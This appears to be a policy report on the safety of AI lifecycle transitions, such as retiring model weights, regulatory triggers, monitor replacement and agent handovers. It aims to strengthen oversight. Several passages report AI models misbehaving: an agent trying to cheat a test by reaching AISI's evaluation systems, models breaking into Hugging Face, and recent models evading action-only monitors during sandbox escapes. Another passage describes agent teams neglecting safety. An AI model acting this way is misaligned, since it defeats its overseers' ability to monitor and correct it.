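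Some people also think that AI models might have interests of their own. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, citing model welfare as one reason. This argument applies even if we are unsure whether models have interests, because deletion is permanent, while storing the files costs very little compared with training a model and lets people decide later.

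The main argument for deleting model weights is that they could be stolen. A thief would get them without the classifiers and monitoring that protected the released system. This danger usually shrinks with time, because a stolen model adds little once better ones are freely available. The case for preservation is therefore strongest for older models and weakest for recent versions without safety training, which a thief could misuse immediately. A company might keep a few such versions for research and delete the rest after a fixed period.

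| Item | After retirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and access keys | Revoke | They serve only to give access |
| Private signing keys | Destroy, and reject new signatures made with them | A thief may already have a copy |
| Public signing keys | Keep | Staff need them to verify old evaluation records |
| Final weights | Encrypt and store offline | Research, investigation and possibly welfare |
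| Surplus checkpoints and versions without safety training | Delete on a set date unless someone justifies keeping them | Each copy is another target |
| Logs | Keep for at least two years | Problems may come to light late |

To store retired models safely, the company should first remove every route from the archive to the systems that serve users. It should record each file's hash, check it regularly and keep a log of every access outside the archive itself. The archive also needs an owner whose duties pass to someone else if that person leaves. It should hold the serving software, system prompt and classifiers as well as the weights, so that experiments can be repeated.

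The encryption key needs as much care as the files. Suppose each person holding part of the key has an independent 10% chance of having left or lost their part by the time someone needs it. If two people each hold half, the chance of losing the weights is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If five people hold parts and any three can reconstruct the key, the chance falls to about 0.9%, and a thief has to obtain three parts instead of two. If the company later decides to delete the model, destroying enough parts makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups.

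Encryption may not protect an archive for as long as the archive is kept. Microsoft warns that attackers can copy encrypted data now and wait for a way to decrypt it. Re-encrypting the files with a better method later won't protect copies that have already been taken, so a company also has to restrict access to the encrypted files.

Anyone who wants to run a preserved model should treat it as a new deployment. Researchers can use it in a sandbox with current monitors and temporary credentials, and shut it down on a date they set in advance.

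## What laws and company policies require when a system changes

For safety purposes, running a retired model again inside a company is a new deployment, but California's and New York's AI laws would not count it as one. Legal duties usually depend on whether a change is "substantial" or "material", which the company making the change usually decides. How much a rule helps during a transition depends on which changes trigger a duty, who decides whether such a change has occurred, how soon the company must act, and whether internal use counts.

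| Rule | Change that triggers a duty | Who decides | What the company must do | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A new purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance | The provider, though authorities can disagree later | Put the changed system through a new assessment | Probably covered |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | A change that undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | The provider | Update its report, before release if the change is deliberate | Arguably covered |
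| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | The developer | Publish a report by the time of release | A summary every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | The developer | The same as in California | A summary every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |

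### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as some medical and hiring tools. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, logging and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a later change that either alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance in a way the provider did not plan for in the original assessment.

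This test also covers changes outside the model. Ferrario and Hatherley list changes to human oversight among those that can require a new assessment. A provider that removes a step in which a doctor can override the system may need a new assessment even though the model's weights are the same. Upgrading a software library can also require one if the upgrade unexpectedly affects compliance.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A provider planning a change should check which date now applies to its system.

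Models such as GPT and Claude fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. A code of practice explains how developers can comply, but it binds only those who sign it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the most powerful models may need a new evaluation after a change in training, in the computing used for each answer or in the available tools. A company must also update its report on a model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier justification has been "materially undermined". If the company changed the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

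The code is useful for transitions because extra tools and computing count as changes even if the weights stay the same. But the company decides which changes are material. If it gives an agent one new tool a week for ten weeks, it could judge each addition too small to matter and never assess all ten together.

The European Commission's guidelines also use a computing-power threshold to define when a modification to a model is substantial. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the threshold works mainly for fine-tuning. Editing a prompt or switching off a classifier uses no training compute, so it could never reach the threshold.

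It is less clear how the AI Act applies to systems used only inside a company. The Act can apply to a system that a company supplies for its own use, and its research exemption covers only systems built solely for scientific research, so an agent that helps develop a commercial product probably isn't exempt. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing a model on the market. But under one of its recitals, or explanatory notes, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system in use. Kwon and Casper think this brings most working internal models within the Act's scope. If they are wrong, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework rather than a detailed report on the internal model.

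### Planned changes to medical software

The AI Act has an exemption for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change does not count as substantial if the provider defined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical software. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a maker gets approval for a set of future changes together with the product.

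Ferrario and Hatherley describe the two main parts of a change plan as a list of the changes the maker expects and a protocol for making them safely. The maker also has to monitor the software's performance in real use. FDA guidance from December 2024 adds an assessment of the planned changes' benefits and risks. Since 2022, US law has let makers release a change without applying again if it follows an approved plan. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

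Suppose a company sells a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs taken with either of two approved cameras, and a doctor reviews every result. The plan lets the company retrain the model every three months. Each new version has to find at least 90% of the diseased eyes in a test set that the company never uses for training. It also can't do more than three percentage points worse than the current version for any age group or either camera.

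| Proposed change | Result under this plan |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new photographs from the approved cameras, and pass every test | The company can release the new version |
| Retrain in the same way, but do five points worse for patients over 70 | The company has to keep the current version |
| Accept photographs from a third camera | Outside the plan, so the company probably needs new approval |
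| Look for glaucoma as well | A new medical purpose, so the company needs new approval |
| Send results to patients without a doctor's review | A new use of the software, so the company needs new approval |

The plan also has to specify how to treat uncertainty in the results. If the new version finds 368 of 400 diseased eyes, it scores 92%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true rate could be as low as 89.3%. With 1,000 diseased eyes in the test set, the low end for the same score would be 90.3%. If the plan only required "at least 90%", the company could apply that threshold to either the score or the low end, whichever allowed the release.

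This approach suits a model with one purpose and a measurable error rate. Nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do differently after retraining, but an AI developer could write plans like these for narrower transitions, such as moving a model to new chips or replacing a monitor. Each plan would specify the tests, the passing scores and the version to restore after a failure. Ideally, someone outside the company would approve it, as the FDA does for medical software, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a regulator that job.

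### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, a term the law does not define. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report.

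New York's amended law, published in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), follows the same approach but is stricter in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They also need the state's agreement to send summaries of internal risks less often than every three months, whereas developers in California can set another reasonable schedule themselves. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

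EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers have to register in New York by 1 January 2027 and that the state's attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company to renew its registration every two years, or sooner if the filed information materially changes. That information is about the company's owners, offices and contacts, so a company could replace its most powerful internal model without having to update its registration.

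Both states' definitions leave out several risky transitions. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Sharing a model with contractors to get their feedback probably falls within this exception. If so, giving 50,000 contractors a model without bioweapon filters would not require a transparency report.

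The definition of a critical safety incident covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic event, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A failed safeguard alone does not qualify, so a company could lose its monitoring for a month and have no incident to report if none of these followed.

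New York's law also omits companies that only host other developers' models, because it does not count them as frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A cloud company that compressed a model before serving it would therefore not have to publish a transparency report, even if the compression changed which requests the model refused.

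California may tighten its AI rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law. Independent testing would reduce reliance on the developer's own judgement, but the state would still need to specify which changes require a new test.

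### What the companies' own frameworks add

Developers define "substantial change" themselves, so the wording of their safety frameworks matters. The dispute over Mythos Preview showed that Anthropic's policy requires a new discussion of risk for a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one, but sets no deadline for deciding whether an internal model is risky enough to require one.

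OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, and agents used only inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. It also requires new work on an existing model if a significant change in how the company deploys it, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for another risk assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that Google's framework also describes safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments".

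OpenAI's wording seems the best suited to transitions, because a company can change how it deploys a model without changing the model. The wording could arguably cover a setting that turns off a filter for thousands of people. Anthropic's internal trigger might cover this too if the setting raised the risk enough, but Google's trigger for later versions depends on what the model can do. In each case the company decides whether the trigger is met, so a team that doesn't realise it has removed a safeguard won't start a new assessment.

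### Why internal systems escape the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law as they stood in January 2026. They found that all four could miss important changes to internal systems.

One reason is unclear scope. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers are expected to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A model can also go from an experiment to an everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it. The federal proposal would ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a purely internal model.

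Kwon and Casper doubt that a rule could easily separate testing from real work, because staff often test a model by using it for real work. A rule that covered every experiment would burden harmless research. Basing the rule on access may be more practical. For example, a review could be required when more than 100 employees can use a model, or when it can change systems the company depends on.

Companies also assess a system at particular times, while it keeps changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it daily in February. By March the system may have quite different abilities, although the company considered each change minor. A summary every three months can also miss a whole stage of a model's lifecycle. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. A 42-day period that began at a random point in a 91-day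 reporting cycle would have about a 54% chance of falling entirely between two summaries.

The company also knows much more than the regulator. Users and researchers may notice when a public chatbot changes, but nobody outside the company can observe an internal system. Regulators in California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments, not the test results behind them. A regulator with the power to demand documents could in theory learn more, but only if it knows the system exists. California protects some employees who report concerns, but this helps only if they recognise the problem and are willing to report it. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants.

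### Reporting on internal risks

Delaney and colleagues, of IAPS, propose a more specific procedure for deciding when a company should report on an internal system.

1. **Compare the system with the company's public ones.** It needs a report if it poses a higher risk because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or has been through a new kind of training that makes bad intentions harder to rule out.
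2. **Check whether the safety case still holds.** A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If a change has undermined it, the company should send the regulator an update within 14 days, covering either the whole argument or only the affected part.
3. **Check the date of the last report.** If three months have passed, the company should send a routine one, which can be brief if little has changed.

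The safety case has to consider means, motive and opportunity, both for the model and for employees who might misuse it. "Opportunity" includes the system's permissions and monitoring. A model that loses its monitor has more opportunity to cause harm, so the company should send an update even if the model itself hasn't changed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require an update when only a system's permissions or monitoring change.

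Under this procedure, adding one tool or editing a system prompt does not by itself require a report. This avoids a lot of paperwork, and the quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. Delaney and colleagues also recommend that companies include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, and that they describe safeguards against malicious employees in a confidential annex so that the report doesn't help those employees.

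The main weakness is that an agent can do a lot of damage in 14 days. The report is useful for the regulator but can't replace a test before the change. The comparison with public systems could also become too lenient over time. If a company's public models grow more dangerous, an internal model can grow more dangerous too without appearing to add risk.

### Three triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation

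After auditing public documentation, Abraham and Bucknall proposed replacing terms such as "material change" with triggers based on what changed and how much the system's behaviour shifted.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system fully again |
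| Drift | A large enough shift in the system's answers to a fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and its score on a test of hacking ability rises from 40% to 52%. If the capability trigger is a rise of ten points, the developer has to repeat the full evaluation.

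The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 would have set off the component trigger immediately, because it changed the prompt. It would probably have set off the drift trigger too, because it was meant to shorten answers. The 3% drop in coding quality would not have reached a ten-point threshold. Anthropic would therefore have had to disclose the edit and update its documentation, but not repeat the full evaluation. That seems about right for a change that made the product slightly worse and not obviously more dangerous.

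The proposal oddly leaves weights off its list of components, so a weight update that stays below the capability and drift thresholds triggers no requirement, while a one-word change to a prompt has to be disclosed. Adding weights to the list would fix this with little added burden. The list should also include after-the-fact monitors, but changes to them should be disclosed to a regulator and not the public, since details of a monitor's weaknesses could help people evade it.

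**Arbitrary thresholds.** Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and leave the numbers to later negotiation. Any cutoff will separate some similar cases, since a gain of 9.9 points is hardly safer than one of 10. Ferrario and Hatherley's example of sorting systems into levels by accuracy has a similar problem. With boundaries at 68% and 90%, a fall from 91% to 89% changes the level, but a fall from 89% to 70% does not. They therefore also recommend telling users about important changes within a level.

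Thresholds can't be very small because, as with staged rollouts, detecting a small change takes thousands of tasks. A sensible regulator would set stricter thresholds for dangerous abilities than for general quality and revise them as evidence accumulates. Even an imperfect numerical threshold seems better than a term that each company interprets for itself, because everyone knows the number in advance.

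A developer could avoid a new evaluation by splitting a large change into small ones. If four updates each add three points to a dangerous capability score, none reaches a five-point threshold when compared with the version before it, although the total gain is 12 points. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version solves this, because the second and fourth updates would each be six points above that version and require a new evaluation. The same method would help with the gradual changes that worry Kwon and Casper.

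Developers could also train a model to do well on the tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but admit that this would not eliminate the problem. Whenever the tests change, the company has to run the old version of the model on the new tests, or the scores won't be comparable. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for outsiders who test systems in good faith, because many companies' contracts could discourage such tests.

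The capability trigger could slow safety fixes because it applies to any significant change in refusals, including an increase. If engineers discovered that a model was helping people make a weapon and tightened a classifier, the fix could require a full evaluation lasting weeks. The component trigger need not delay a fix, since the company can disclose the change afterwards and software can write most of the log entry.

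The rule should therefore make an exception for urgent fixes, as with staged rollouts. A company could release a change that only restricts the system before completing the full evaluation, which would be due by a fixed deadline. If a fix might also weaken another safeguard, the company could run a short set of safety tests first.

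## Which transitions deserve the most scrutiny

Laws and company policies mostly let developers decide which changes matter, and no developer can check every change equally thoroughly. Operators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and hospitals have faced this problem for decades. Their experience suggests that transitions are often riskier than steady operation, although the best-known figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

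### Starting up a chemical plant

Chemical accidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Safety Digest*. The board took this figure from a 1995 handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored group. The center relied on insurance broker Marsh McLennan's 1992 survey of large property losses. The figure therefore describes expensive accidents from more than 30 years ago.

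It is also unclear whether "five times" refers to incidents per hour or total incidents. CCPS found that most incidents occur during start-up, which takes up only a small part of a plant's life. If the hourly rate were five times as high during start-up, a plant would have to spend more than a sixth of its time starting up for most of its incidents to happen then. A plant that spent 2% of its time starting up would have only about 9% of its incidents during start-up. If "five times" refers to the total, start-up would account for 83% of incidents, and the hourly rate at that same plant would be 245 times as high during start-up as at other times.

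The board's own cases fit the lower estimate better. CSB (2005) reported that three of the 38 major incidents it had investigated since 1998 (8%) happened while continuous equipment was starting up. Those three incidents killed 22 people. The full share is higher, because the board had also investigated start-up accidents involving other equipment. A 2010 study found that half of refinery incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, a much broader category than start-ups alone. ExxonMobil led that study, according to Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'*.

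The reasons for the extra risk may be more useful to AI companies than the figures. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety bulletin *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) lists vague instructions, lack of practice, new or modified equipment, time pressure and tired staff. Several of these contributed to an explosion that killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008. The plant was restarting after a long outage to upgrade its control system. The company had not applied its standard pre-start review to the new controls, and it had not tested and calibrated the equipment or properly trained the operators. An AI company could make the same mistakes when it replaces a monitor and restarts its agents.

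But the fivefold figure is no guide to the size of the risk in AI. AI engineers can rehearse a restart on a copy of the system as often as they like and automate most of the steps, which nobody can do with a tank of hot chemicals. On the other hand, an AI agent can take thousands of actions before anyone notices a mistake.

### Nuclear reactors during shutdown

A reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. Travers (2000), in *Proposed Staff Plan for Low Power and Shutdown Risk Analysis Research*, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the risk during shutdown could be comparable to the risk at full power, and that human error seemed to dominate it. In 1990, a truck driver at the Vogtle plant in Georgia backed into a pole and cut off the outside power during a refuelling outage. One emergency generator was out for maintenance, and the other stopped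 twice. Operators took 36 minutes to get it running properly, and the cooling water warmed by 46°F (26°C).

Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, modelled shutdown risk at a real plant as it was in 2012. They estimated that equipment failures, operator errors and power cuts would damage the reactor core during shutdown about once in 77,000 years. One of the most dangerous states is *midloop*, in which operators lower the water level and would have little time to respond if cooling failed. Draining too much water on the way into midloop accounted for 10% of the total risk. Two states with far more water, which gives operators far more time to respond, together accounted for about 45%, because they last a long time and much of the safety equipment is out for maintenance.

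A long, calm period with safeguards missing can therefore be riskier than a short, tense one. The ranking can also change as safeguards improve. When Wood and colleagues added newer backup equipment to the model, the total risk halved, the share from the two calm states fell to 24%, and the share from overdraining rose to 19%. An AI company should likewise rank its transitions again after it fixes the worst one.

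These figures come from a model, not a count of accidents, and the researchers used their judgement to set the failure rates for the backup equipment. Travers warned that the main risks varied from plant to plant and that methods for analysing the transitions themselves needed improvement. AI companies have even less data on how often their safeguards fail.

### Handovers between doctors

Hospital researchers have studied whether better handovers reduce harm. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a method called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. At the end of a shift, the outgoing doctor explains how ill each patient is, summarises the case, lists the remaining tasks and describes what to do if something goes wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. The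 hospitals also trained their doctors, and senior staff observed handovers and gave feedback.

The researchers compared six months before the programme with the same months afterwards, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that these rates fell because the nurses collecting the data recorded fewer problems. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

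However, the study had no separate comparison group of hospitals, and the nurses knew which period they were recording. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. One hospital with an unusually high error rate contributed a lot to the average, and without it the overall fall would have been about 17%. The study also could not separate the effect of the script from that of the training.

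A later study covered 32 hospitals, and Harvard Medical School reports that harmful events fell by 47%. But the study counted reported events related to handovers, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), and staff don't report every event. Neither study compared the risk of a handover with the risk of ordinary care. The research supports AI companies using a fixed structure when one human team hands a system to another, but it doesn't show whether the method would help with handovers between software components.

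### Seven criteria

Scrutiny should depend on how much harm could happen unseen and how severe it would be. Three criteria come from the formula for unobserved actions: actions per hour, duration and loss of coverage. Two more criteria affect severity: the system's permissions and how easily people can reverse its actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly argues that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

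Predictable transitions deserve more scrutiny because an intruder or dishonest employee who knows when monitoring will be weak can wait for that moment. Frequent transitions create more opportunities for failure, but they also give staff practice, which operators of rarely restarted chemical plants lack.

Adding up scores for the seven criteria would be misleading, because an agent that can only read public web pages needs little scrutiny even if it scores badly on everything else. The table lists the transitions that need the most scrutiny first. H, M and L stand for high, medium and low concern.

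| Transition | Permissions | Actions per hour | Duration | Coverage lost | Hard to reverse | Predictable | Frequency | Scrutiny | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance or failure of monitors | H | H | L | H | H | H | M | High | Agents keep all their access while nobody can see what they do |
| First internal use | H | M | M | M | H | M | L | High | A model that staff don't yet understand gets real tools and credentials |
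| Testing and feedback with reduced safeguards | M | H | H | H | H | M | H | High | The company removes protection on purpose, and outsiders have already suffered harm |
| Rollback and restart | H | M | L | M | M | L | M | Medium | Old flaws and permissions can return while staff are under pressure |
| Moves between hosts | M | H | M | M | M | M | M | Medium | The model may arrive without some of its safeguards |
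| Retirement | M | L | H | H | H | L | L | Medium | Little happens, but a forgotten key can work for years |
| Changes to a system in use | M | H | M | L | M | L | H | Medium | Most changes do little harm, but they reach many users |
| Evaluated checkpoint to served model | M | H | M | L | M | L | L | Medium | Monitors usually run, but the test results may describe a different version |

These ratings are judgements that suit a company whose agents can change important systems. A company that only offers a chatbot might put releases and updates first, because almost all of its risk comes from what the chatbot tells users. Individual changes can also deserve more scrutiny than their category usually does. A prompt edit that gives an agent access to payments should get the same scrutiny as first internal use, and so should the release of a model close to a danger threshold.

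### Comparing a short transition with a long one

Suppose a company uses one agent to administer its servers and another to answer customers. Twice a year it replaces the first agent's monitor, which takes four hours. About once a week it updates the second agent's prompt and takes a day to confirm that monitoring still works. These figures are invented.

| | Replacing the server agent's monitor | Updating the customer agent's prompt |
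|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 2 | 50 |
| Hours each time | 4 | 24 |
| Actions per hour | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of actions unseen | 90% | 10% |
| Unseen actions a year | 14,400 | 240,000 |
| Harmful ones, at 1 in 100,000 | 0.144 | 2.4 |
| Cost of each harmful action | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Expected cost a year | $720,000 | $24,000 |

The prompt updates produce almost 17 times as many unseen actions as replacing the monitor, but replacing the monitor has 30 times the expected cost. The replacement is also cheaper to protect, since extra staff would have to watch for only eight hours a year, compared with 1,200 for the prompt updates.

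The order depends on the $5 million estimate. If the company could restore its servers from backups, a harmful action might cost only $100,000. The expected cost of replacing the monitor would then be $14,400 a year, which is less than that of the prompt updates. If the company isn't sure that the backups work, it can weight the two estimates by their probabilities. Replacing the monitor comes first if the higher estimate has more than about a 1.4% chance of being right.

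Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, and anyone can move a transition up the list by imagining a worse disaster. It would be more useful to rank the transitions with both low and high estimates, then investigate whatever changes the order. In this case, the company could try to restore a server from its backups, which would probably take an afternoon.

### What companies and outside researchers prioritise

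Anthropic's risk reports concentrate on what its models could do during internal use and how well it monitors them. The first report left out the platforms where contractors gave feedback, and Anthropic made those a priority only after it found the gap in its filters. OpenAI also tightened its controls on training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The companies know their own systems best, but their priorities have partly followed their latest incidents.

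In January 2025, METR was already arguing for checks before internal use. Kwon and Casper also focus on internal systems, because laws cover them poorly. Abraham and Bucknall give more attention to releases and silent updates, which outsiders can at least partly observe. The proposal by Delaney and colleagues is closest to the ranking above, because it treats the loss of a monitor as a reason to report. Companies and researchers both give less attention to retirement, although Microsoft's old signing key and test account show how much damage incomplete retirement can do.

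Proposals that assume a model may act against its overseers favour extra checks where a system gains new access or its monitor changes.

Ordinary misconfiguration, however, explains most of the known cases, including the contractors' missing filters, the open connection in Anthropic's tests and Microsoft's lost logs. This is a good reason to spend most of the effort on routine checks, such as reviewing settings and sending test messages. Known cases aren't a random sample, though, because companies mainly find failures that leave a trace.

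A mistake in the set-up can also combine with bad behaviour by the model. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because it had been accidentally misconfigured. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI learned of the attempt through a security alert, and no damage resulted. Correct settings would have prevented the incident.

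### Models are becoming harder to monitor

A new model can make a monitor less effective even when the monitor itself hasn't changed. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute warned in May 2026 that oversight might erode as AI develops, in a report based on 25 expert interviews. During its pre-release tests of new models, AISI then tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

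AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI models now solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what their written reasoning reveals. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute doesn't think other monitoring methods can fully replace written reasoning yet.

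Even with high coverage, a monitor may recognize fewer harmful actions when the model changes. If its recognition rate falls from 90% to 70%, it misses 30% of the harmful actions it sees instead of 10%. A company should therefore treat a new model as a change to the monitor too, and test the two together before widening access. This is another reason to put first internal use near the top of the list.

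### Responsibility in teams of agents

AI agents increasingly pass work to one another, and they can leave a safety problem to each other much as people do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model, with one agent managing the work and eight writing code. In one task, they had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

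With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't use tests of one agent, or even tests of the same team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

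Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix any danger they noticed. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the difference, although a statistical adjustment can't prove it. The link was weaker in the news task. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, though it had to support them with quotations.

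The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did sending all concerns to the manager or having agents review each other's work. The study covered only Claude models, and none of its tasks involved a lifecycle transition. Still, it suggests that an agent in charge of safety needs the power to fix problems in other agents' work, and a person in charge of a transition probably does too.

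### A minimum handover procedure

Any transition that needs close scrutiny should go through at least the following five steps. For routine changes, software can do most of the work and a person can approve the result.

1. Name one owner who can delay or stop the transition. The owner writes down what will change, which safeguards must work afterwards and what to do if they don't. As in I-PASS, whoever takes over the system repeats the plan back, so that any misunderstanding comes out before the change.
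2. Keep the old monitor running until the new one has proved that it works. If the two can't run together, pause the agents in between.
3. Reduce the system's permissions before the change starts. Engineers will be tempted to restore them, or to switch off a safeguard, while they look for a fault. CSB warns chemical plants never to bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting a start-up.
4. Send a harmless test event along the same route as real traffic. It should trigger the new monitor and reach a person, and a second event should confirm that the system still blocks prohibited actions.
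5. Declare an explicit end. The owner records the time and the test results, restores the permissions and switches off the old monitor. If the tests haven't passed by the deadline, the restrictions stay in place and someone more senior decides what to do.

Staff may skip the last step of a transition because the system already seems to be in its new state. In 2002, five weeks after a chemical plant in Mississippi shut down a distillation column, the column exploded and injured three workers. Staff thought they had isolated it, but steam was leaking through the valves and heating 1,200 gallons of chemicals left inside. The US Chemical Safety Board now advises plants to keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby, and to specify in advance when staff must empty it.
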